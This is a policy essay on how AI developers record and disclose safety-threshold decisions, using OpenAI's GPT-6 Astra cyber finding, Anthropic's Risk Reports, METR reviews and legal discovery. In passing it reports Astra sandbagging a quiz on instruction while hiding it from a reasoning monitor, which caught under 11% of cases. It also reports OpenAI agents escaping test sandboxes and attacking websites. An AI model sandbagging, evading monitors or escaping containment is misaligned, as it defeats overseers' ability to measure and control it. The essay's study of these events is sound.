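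A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not say outright in which way Astra met the threshold, but its summary of the finding resembles the first.

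The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's experts, who gave Astra a target and let it work without advice. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company, got more mixed results. In its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. Astra found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

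To its credit, OpenAI published this result, which is the closest thing to dissent in the public record. It did not explain how it reconciled the result with its own conclusion. Perhaps "fully hardened" is a stricter category than "hardened", or perhaps OpenAI preferred to be cautious. The next team to apply the threshold will need to know, because they could cite Astra as a precedent for a low bar or a high one. A short note on interpretation would settle it. The reasoning in this one is invented, but the results are real:

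> We count a system as hardened if it has its maker's standard protections, even if specialists could secure it further. We count "many" as met because Astra broke a browser and an operating system in our tests, and phones and cloud databases in Irregular's tests. Astra's failures against fully hardened targets do not change our finding.

### The update that was supposed to come first

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but that did not happen. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds and then released it under the same framework. In November, OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, as a post rather than a new version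 of the policy.

"Expect" is weaker than "commit", so OpenAI didn't break a promise. But the missing update was meant to fill a gap in the 2025 framework, which set out security controls for models at High but none for models at Critical. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified such controls. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

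It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI followed the halt rule. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding. It could argue that the rule didn't apply until it had made the finding, and that by then it had specified the safeguards in practice. That defence is reasonable, but readers have to construct it themselves. In the 18 August post, OpenAI said it would develop the framework further to cover its new safeguards. But it did not explain how it applied the halt rule, or mention that it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, in that post or in those of 7 August and 1 September.

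### Five determinations compared

Google DeepMind prepared for uncertain cases by setting an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds. A model that reaches the alert threshold may soon reach the main one. In 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its first main threshold for cyberattacks but had reached the alert threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. OpenAI had no such category for a model close to a threshold when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

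The table shows which parts of five determinations a reader can fill in from public documents.

| Field | Claude Opus 4, weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | ChatGPT agent, biology | Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | GPT-6 Astra, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Partly: the product but not the model inside it | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence | Yes | In summary | Yes | Partly: some of it was subjective | Mostly: OpenAI withheld the names of its targets |
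| Threshold text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion | No finding, but protections applied | Not reached, but alert threshold reached | No finding, but treated as High | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: OpenAI did not reconcile Irregular's result |
| Dissent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decision-maker | By role | Not clear | By role | By role | By role |

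The companies' threshold text is well documented, mainly because they or others have kept the old policies. Nobody can complete the record of dissent for any of the five. There may have been no dissent, but a reader can't distinguish a unanimous decision from one that half the committee opposed. A note such as "The committee was unanimous" or "Two members thought the evidence too weak" would be enough, without names.

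OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged the safeguards for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, describing Astra's abilities to reporters, but she may not have been the one who decided.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Astra's system card is very long, but readers still cannot check some of its conclusions. OpenAI found that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. On one test, Astra solved 78% of real problems that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI wrote that this was below its pass mark, but did not state the pass mark in the text. Some readers would think that a model with this score was already a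 capable assistant.

The decision on safeguards has the same gap. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, but readers can't tell whether 85% would have been too low. The framework requires OpenAI to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard and to assess the remaining risk. The public summary of the internal Safeguards Report doesn't appear to include those standards.

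Important doubts can also appear far from the conclusions they affect. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it cheats on its own. But the result weakens any finding that Astra is below a threshold, and OpenAI reports it in the chapter on monitoring instead of beside those findings.

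Developers have good reasons to leave out some details. OpenAI withheld the names of the software Astra broke into because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet, and it keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private because they could help an attacker. Anthropic also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and personal privacy, or to comply with the law. Each redaction must be visible in the public version, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for it.

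Publishing a test can ruin it too, since later models may learn the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI had to build a private version of the test from newer flaws to get a result it could trust.

These reasons justify hiding the questions, the targets and the attack methods, but seldom the pass mark. Knowing that a model needed 85% on a secret test doesn't help an attacker much, and it lets outsiders see whether the company later lowers the pass mark. OpenAI published both the scores and the pass marks for the biology tests. Before replacing two old tests, it reported them one last time and gave its reasons for dropping them.

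Developers should also preserve the determination as it stood at release. OpenAI edited Astra's system card several times in the following month and listed the edits in a change log, which is good practice. One edit removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The chart concerned how Astra reasons about being graded, which wasn't central to the Critical finding, but an auditor may want to see everything the public saw at release.

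## Internal decision records and who may see them

Public determinations seldom mention dissent or explain close calls, but a company's own files may do both. A successor can use those files only if someone recorded the reasons, stored them where others can find them, and gave the successor access. Developers promise a fair amount of documentation but say much less about who may read it.

### What the companies promise to write down

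OpenAI promises to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, as well as the reports the group receives. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The summary doesn't have to include the reasoning, so an employee could learn that the group recommended a release without learning why.

The promise covers the group's advice, but the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision. If the chief executive overruled the group, the file might contain a good account of the advice but no reason for rejecting it. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap. Under it, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A successor would find those conditions especially useful,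 though OpenAI doesn't say which employees can read them.

At Anthropic, the experts who draft each Risk Report ask colleagues for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Those comments go with the report to the executives who approve it, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A written objection should therefore reach the board even if the drafters disagreed with it. This works best if Anthropic passes on the comments themselves rather than a summary, but its policy doesn't specify which.

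The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and Anthropic's policy does not require the officer to write them down. These calls are the "case law" that Drake Thomas described. A log of each question, its answer and a one-sentence explanation would preserve most of this case law.

Google DeepMind has published less about its internal records. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council would review its plans for models that reached an alert threshold. The framework included little about what the councils would record.

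### Who can see what

The table shows what each reader can expect to see, based on the companies' policies and the laws and codes that apply to them. "Unknown" means the company does not appear to have said.

| Reader | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to the policy's owner | No specific promise | No specific promise | Unknown |
| Decision-makers | The full Risk Report, with internal and any outside feedback | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports for the advisory group, and its recommendations for the chief executive | Plans for models at an alert threshold; the rest is unknown |
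| Other staff | A lightly redacted Risk Report for everyone with regular clearance, and the full one for at least 200 people | A summary on request | Unknown |
| Board | The decision, the full report and the internal feedback, which also go to the Trust | A committee can review decisions; what it routinely receives is unclear | Unknown |
| External reviewer | In a formal review, nearly everything in the Risk Report | Whatever OpenAI chooses to share | Unknown |
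| Regulator | Unredacted framework and model reports for the EU AI Office; summaries of risks from internal use for California's emergency services office | The same | The same |
| Public | A Risk Report with the redactions marked | Test results and the reasoning for a release, possibly redacted or summarised | The framework and safety reports on models |

The successor has the weakest position in the table. A new Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic would receive every future Risk Report, but nothing in the policy entitles the officer to the predecessor's drafts, rejected options or notes. The company would probably hand these over if asked, but the new officer would need to know they exist to ask for them.

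A company could solve much of this with an index that all its policy staff can read, even if they can't open every record on it. Each entry would give the decision's subject, its date, and the name of someone who can grant access. If the subject would reveal something sensitive, the entry could use a neutral title.

### From all cleared staff to 200

Version 3.4 of the RSP guarantees access to unredacted Risk Reports to 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had that guarantee. Everyone else with that clearance now gets a "minimally-redacted" version.

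Anthropic argues that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, and this is a strong reason. A full Risk Report might describe which kinds of misbehaviour the company's monitoring misses, and each extra reader adds another account that a thief could take over.

The drawback is that fewer people can notice when a report is wrong or leaves out too much. The policy's minimum of 200 people stays the same as the company grows, so it covers one employee in 20 at a company of 4,000 but one in 50 at 10,000. The policy also doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200. If most of them are executives and people who worked on the report, few will be independent enough to criticise it.

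A report on highly capable models needs an outside review if its redactions hide information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this test. Anthropic notes that if none of them does, the many employees who have the unredacted version can object. The company may soon need these objections, after its November finding on automated AI research.

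Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction covers only the public version, so the other staff may not know what has been removed from theirs.

The loss may be smaller than one would expect from the numbers, because 200 careful readers could catch more than thousands who never open a long report. Anthropic could reduce the loss further by marking the redactions in the staff version and reserving some of the 200 places for staff whose teams had no part in the report.

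### Redactions and the people who check them

Anthropic accepts several reasons for redacting a Risk Report. Protecting intellectual property is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because it can cover almost anything about how the company trains its models.

In a formal external review, Anthropic can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. It must choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewers have 30 days to comment on the report's reasoning and redactions, including whether the redacted material affects any of their disagreements with Anthropic. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

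In August 2026 the Trust had not yet used its power to request such a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But METR had already examined some of Anthropic's earlier reports, and more reviews followed that autumn:

- **October 2025.** For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them.
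- **February and March 2026.** METR reviewed two versions of the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the unredacted text of each. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and again in March, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.
- **20 October 2026.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the August report. They worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.
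- **5 November 2026.** For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private August report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- **The same day.** METR also published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let it state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

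The veto in the 20 October review would be hard to reconcile with the freedom the RSP gives formal reviewers. Anthropic has since changed its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it can't publish everything that bears on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto their conclusions. The six may now see more than many of Anthropic's own staff.

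The November redactions show how much information readers can lose even when the reviewer is free to publish a verdict. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is both a commercial and a safety reason, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company should keep a similar table for its own reports, adding who decided on each redaction and what would make the redaction unnecessary.

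A public report can also leave out a company's doubts. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low. The public statement was therefore defensible, but Anthropic's threshold depends on a doubling of the pace of progress, and readers of the public report wouldn't have known how close the call was.

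In an unusual internal check, Anthropic also gave its model Claude access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section of the August report misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. Claude reviewed the section for 24 minutes and called it candid. But it objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and thought the company could have published a less specific account. The review also revealed that Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

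The Next Web reports that Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A Claude model has a conflict of interest when it reviews an assessment of Claude models, as Claude acknowledged, so its review can't replace an outside one. But such a review takes little effort and can reveal a disagreement that the drafters left out. The people who disagreed should still check the summary.

OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, but its framework doesn't provide for an outsider to check those cuts.

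### Reporting a broken rule

Complaints that a company broke its policy are part of the policy's history, because they show where a rule was unclear or too hard to follow. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document the report and its findings, and update the board every quarter, even on complaints it rejects. OpenAI promises to track possible breaches and investigate them appropriately.

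In March 2026, Anthropic announced that the month before it had also given staff a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. If five people ask about the same sentence, the drafters should probably rewrite it. The company could add the questions and answers to the policy's file with names removed.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

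The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists in the same way, and it doesn't give anyone a right to read the company's records. An employee who never sees the full risk assessment may not know there is anything to report, which is another drawback of sharing it with fewer people.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That helps a departing drafter who wants to criticise the company, but whoever takes over the drafting still needs access to the internal decision records.

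### Handing over the file

The best time to prepare a handover is before anyone resigns, because the owner of a policy may leave angry, ill or at a day's notice. The owner should update an index of decisions whenever the company makes one. For an invented developer, it might look like this:

| Decision | Status | Dissent | Location | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare biological risk with the tools of 2021 | In force | None | Policy folder, file 14 | All policy staff |
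| Count a system as hardened if it has its maker's standard protections | In force, review due in March | Two committee members wanted a stricter test | Restricted folder, file 22 | Safety committee and policy owner |
| Rate the risk from contractors' access as very low | Replaced by file 31 | One security engineer | Restricted folder, file 25 | Security team and policy owner |

The status column prevents a successor from relying on a conclusion that the company has withdrawn. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later found that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 users of its human feedback platforms. In August it changed the February rating to low, so someone who found only the February report would have the wrong rating.

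When the owner does leave, the handover has five steps:

1. The owner brings the index up to date and adds a list of open questions, such as an ambiguous word that nobody has had to interpret yet.
2. The owner asks anyone who dissented to check that the record states their view fairly.
3. The owner moves every record out of personal folders and accounts, and the company gives the successor permission to open them.
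4. The successor answers three questions using only the file.
5. The owner marks the answers and fills the gaps before leaving.

Someone other than the owner should choose the questions, because the owner will be tempted to pick decisions with good records. One question should be about a reason, one about an application and one about a disagreement. For the invented developer, they could be:

- Why do we compare biological risk with the tools of 2021, and what would justify changing the year?
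- Would a browser with its standard protections count as a hardened system?
- Why did two committee members want a stricter test, and has anything happened since to support them?

An hour should be enough. If the successor can't find an answer, the owner can add it that afternoon. A confident wrong answer is worse, because it means the file is misleading and the next reader would probably make the same mistake. If the owner has already left, a colleague who took part in the decisions can mark the answers, and the company can offer to pay the former owner to answer questions for a few hours.

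The test takes perhaps a day of two people's time. A successor might pass it and still lack the record of a decision that nobody asked about. Repeating the test each year with a new employee and different questions would find more gaps, even if nobody was leaving.

Several signs suggest that a handover would fail:

- **The decision is in a chat channel.** Someone wrote "fine by me" under a long thread, and a newcomer can't tell which proposal they approved. The owner should copy the outcome and the reason into the file the same day.
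- **Software deletes the discussion automatically.** Many companies erase old messages on a schedule, and close the accounts of people who leave. The owner should find out both dates, and the company's lawyers should confirm which records it has to keep.
- **Nobody made a record in the first place.** The setting that switched off Anthropic's filters on its feedback platforms also switched off the logging that could have revealed the problem, which lasted 11 months. Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could search them later for signs of misuse.
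- **The links work only for their author.** The successor should open each one while the author is still there to fix it.
- **The index contains no dissent.** Everyone may have agreed for three years, but it is more likely that the owner left the disagreements out.

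## Writing candidly when records can be used in court

A company's record of doubts and disagreements about its safety policy is useful to the drafters' successors, but also to anyone suing the company. An engineer who writes "I think this safeguard is too weak" may have to explain that sentence to an opposing lawyer years later. Legal protections cover much less of a policy's history than drafters might hope, but sparse records also carry legal risks.

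### How a memo becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. This process, called discovery, covers emails, chat messages, drafts and private notes as well as formal reports, though a judge can refuse demands that are disproportionate to the case. Government investigators can often subpoena records before they sue anyone. Restricting a file to a few people or delaying its publication for years doesn't exempt it from these demands. Lawyers can also question the person who wrote a document under oath, and in federal court they can generally use an employee's statements about their work as evidence against the employer.

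Many claims depend on what a company knew. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen, which is easier with a memo that predicted the harm. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, require more. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. A corporation generally has to pay punitive damages only if someone senior took part in the conduct or approved it, which gives companies a perverse incentive to keep warnings from their leaders.

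Plaintiffs already make such claims against AI companies. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings when the state sued it in June 2026. These cases concern harm to chatbot users, but internal warnings could also matter as evidence after a catastrophe.

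A memo can also help the company that wrote it. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, which it said was meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". If the drafters had recorded this intent in a note in April 2025, that note would have been much better evidence than an explanation written when the model was released.

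### SB 53's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The rule exempts a company's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Managers who announce that a model passed every test, without asking the testers, may honestly believe it, but their statement probably isn't reasonable. A company that calls a risk low after careful testing should be exempt even if later research proves the assessment wrong. It will need to show what it knew when it made the statement, and a dated record is the obvious way to do that.

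Private records create the most legal risk when they differ from public ones. A lawyer could call Anthropic's public August 2026 Risk Report misleading because it left out the private version's admission that AI might have doubled the speed of the company's research. Anthropic could answer with the rest of the private text, which put its best estimate just below a doubling. Without that text, Anthropic would have avoided the awkward admission but lost much of its defence. Including the admission in the public report would have been safer still.

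### Jurors and cost-benefit analysis

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that American juries punish companies for analysing risks at all. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reported an experiment in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a car accident. In each scenario, the carmaker had decided against a safety improvement, but the scenarios differed in whether and how it had first compared the costs and benefits. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis. Even a sound analysis of the kind government agencies use didn't protect the company.

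Another result was stranger. To compare costs with benefits, a company has to put a money value on preventing a death, and jurors awarded more when the company had used a higher value. Viscusi's explanation was anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number one has just seen. For example, suppose a repair costs $40 million and would save 10 lives, or $4 million per life. One carmaker values a life at $1 million and another at $3 million, so both reject the repair. The second took safety more seriously, but its jurors have a larger number in mind when they set the damages. (These figures are invented.)

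Viscusi saw the same pattern in real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old was thrown from a minivan and killed when its rear door opened in a crash. Chrysler had put the cost of a better latch at $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi thought jurors would compare the 50 cents with the child's death and ignore how unlikely the accident was.

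A judge cut the first award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the second. In the Chrysler case, the family's lawyers had also accused the company of calculating that concealing the defect would be cheaper than fixing it. Jurors who believed that may have been punishing the concealment.

The experiments also have limits. Participants answered a survey rather than sitting through a trial, and when Viscusi (2002) tested the question again in *Punitive Damages*, awards varied with how lawyers presented the analysis. The use of mock jurors to criticise real juries is also disputed. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* attacked a related article on hindsight that Viscusi co-wrote. Judges may also react differently from jurors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk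 than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

The difference between judges and jurors matters for AI developers because judges, not juries, decide claims under California's unfair-competition law. Viscusi's results are therefore more relevant to a damages suit by the victims of an attack, which a jury could decide. Few safety policy records put a price on a life, but a memo comparing a two-week launch delay with the chance of a biological attack could well provoke the same anger.

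### The Ford Pinto memo

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised by jurors' hostility to cost-benefit analyses, given the Ford Pinto scandal. MacCoun repeated the familiar but partly wrong story that Ford used such an analysis to reject a safety change that would have cost $11 per Pinto.

In 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised a Ford memo that weighed the cost of preventing fuel fires against the benefits:

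| | Ford's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost | $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million |
| Deaths prevented | 180, at $200,000 each |
| Serious burns prevented | 180, at $67,000 each |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100, at $700 each |
| Total benefit | About $49.5 million |

The next year a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

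In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out that Ford had written the memo for the federal traffic safety agency, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, and that it wasn't about the Pinto's design. The memo, which the Grimshaw jury never saw, covered cars and light trucks across the American industry and used the agency's own $200,000 figure.

Ford's critics were wrong about the famous memo, but they still had a fair case against the company. The jury saw other documents about cost, including one in which Ford staff recommended delaying better protection for fuel tanks until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. The appeals court concluded that Ford could have fixed the danger cheaply and had balanced lives against profits.

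A drafter can't prevent this kind of misreading, but can make it easier to correct. The first line of any risk analysis should state which decision it was for, which models it covers and who asked for it.

### What the law protects

Lawmakers and judges have sometimes protected candid records. The table shows the main examples and their gaps.

| Protection | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
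| Attorney-client privilege | Confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice | The underlying facts, and business advice |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | Safety measures taken after an injury, if a plaintiff offers them to prove fault | Other uses, such as showing that a measure was feasible when the company denies it |
| Self-critical analysis privilege | A company's frank review of its own conduct | Many courts reject it |
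| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Analyses that healthcare providers prepare for registered safety organisations | Ordinary medical records |
| Federal law on transport accidents | The National Transportation Safety Board's own reports, in suits for damages | Investigators' factual reports |
| EU Code of Practice, recital (j) | Signatories accept that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing | It doesn't keep the report out of court |

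Attorney-client privilege is the privilege companies use most. If a drafter asks the company's lawyer whether a new threshold complies with SB 53, both the question and the answer are probably privileged. The fact that a model failed 14 of 200 tests is not privileged, even if the drafter mentions it in the same email, and the other side can ask the testers about it. Copying a lawyer on a discussion about biology also doesn't make it legal advice.

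Most of the reasons for a safety policy are technical or commercial, so legal privilege won't cover them. A company can also lose the privilege by showing a protected memo to an outside evaluator, or by arguing in its defense that it followed its lawyers' advice. A legal department that guards its privileged files carefully may also keep them from the next policy owner.

Rule 407 exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up more isolated testing environments after the attack on Hugging Face. In a federal negligence case, a plaintiff generally couldn't use that improvement to prove that the old environments were inadequate. But the rule wouldn't exclude a memo written before the attack that recommended the same change.

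A developer shouldn't rely on the self-critical analysis privilege to keep its internal safety work out of court. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a cruise company's routine safety reviews. The court thought companies already had enough reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. A California state court rejected the privilege in 1996 because only the legislature can create a privilege under California law.

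The healthcare and transport shields are stronger because legislators wrote them for particular kinds of report. AI developers have no equivalent.

### What California used against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 shows how little a government may need from a company's private files to begin a case. In the introduction to the complaint, the Attorney General relies mainly on OpenAI's public assurances, the company's answers to investigators, and what happened in July. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California calls these statements misleading because hundreds of agents got out and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

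OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint also quotes current and former employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire, says that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, including its Preparedness Framework. The framework reportedly called for continuous monitoring, which the state alleges OpenAI failed to put in place. If the report is right, the safety policy itself is part of the case against the company.

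Withholding documents didn't prevent the suit. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and treats this as further evidence that the company avoids accountability. No court has yet tested these allegations, and OpenAI may have good legal grounds for resisting the subpoenas.

### Does protection produce candour?

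People who favour stronger protection argue that nobody will write down their honest reasons if a plaintiff can read them aloud to a jury. A recent lawsuit gives them some support. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Two days later, four nonprofits quoted the warning against the company in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They also used chief executives' estimates of the danger.

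In 2001 Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, and reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. But the same law made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. The law also mainly protected individuals from punishment, rather than their employers from lawsuits.

Opponents reply that companies use privilege to hide wrongdoing. Their best example is a 2006 ruling in which a federal judge found that American cigarette companies had used lawyers to conceal research on the dangers of smoking. A broad privilege for AI safety reviews would tempt a developer to label every awkward test result as part of a review.

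Silence also carries legal risk. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Google, Meta and SpaceX had said less, but the nonprofits sued them as well. Anthropic would also have taken a risk by leaving the insurance warning out of its filing, since investors can sue over undisclosed dangers.

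The evidence supports narrow legal protection better than broad protection. Legislators could protect incident reports that developers send to an independent safety body, as they did in healthcare, and leave the companies' own decision records open to discovery. Companies have reasons besides candour to keep those records, such as compliance with the EU Code, and a company without them will struggle to show that it acted reasonably.

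Anthropic was candid without any such shield in October 2024, when it published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of its first RSP. Besides the round of tests that it finished three days late, it reported that:

- it had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests
- some tests might have drawn slightly better performance from the models if it had used standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers

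Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had created more than minimal risk, and explained why. For example, the models were far enough from the thresholds that slightly better scores would not have changed the result. But Anthropic made that judgment itself, and mild admissions like these take less courage to publish than admissions of shortfalls that put people in danger.

### Two reasons rewritten

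Drafters who worry about lawsuits tend to write vaguely, while drafters who forget about them may exaggerate. The first habit produces reasons like "We adjusted the testing schedule in line with operational priorities." A plaintiff would ask what those priorities were, and so would a successor. An accurate version might read:

> 14 June 2027. We will run the full cybersecurity tests every six months instead of every three, because our five testers cannot finish them properly in three. We could now miss a dangerous improvement for up to six months. To reduce that risk, we will run a one-day test after each major training run. We considered hiring contractors but could not give them secure access in time. We will return to three months when we have eight testers.

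The second habit produces messages like "This filter is a joke. We're basically helping terrorists, and management only cares about the launch date." The writer may be right to worry, but a reader can't tell what the filter did wrong. A better version would be:

> 9 March 2027. The filter missed 14 of 200 test requests for help with dangerous pathogens. I think this is too many, because an attacker can try again. I recommend delaying the launch by two weeks to improve the filter. I have not tested whether the answers to the missed requests would help a novice.

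This version is still awkward for the company, perhaps more so, because it contains a number. It leaves out only a guess about other people's motives and a claim the writer couldn't support. Writers should also avoid legal conclusions such as "we are being negligent", which they usually aren't qualified to draw. But a company that trains its staff to write this way must not use the training to soften warnings. Someone who thinks people could die should write that and explain why.

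Whoever makes the decision should reply to any warning in the same file, because an unanswered warning can be strong evidence for a plaintiff. If the launch goes ahead, the reply should explain why the committee accepted the risk. Anyone who later finds a mistake should add a new dated entry and leave the original unchanged.

### Legal holds

Companies may usually delete old records on a regular schedule unless a law requires them to keep them. But once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, it has to preserve whatever might be relevant. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to the staff concerned to stop deleting records, and the IT department switches off automatic deletion for those staff.

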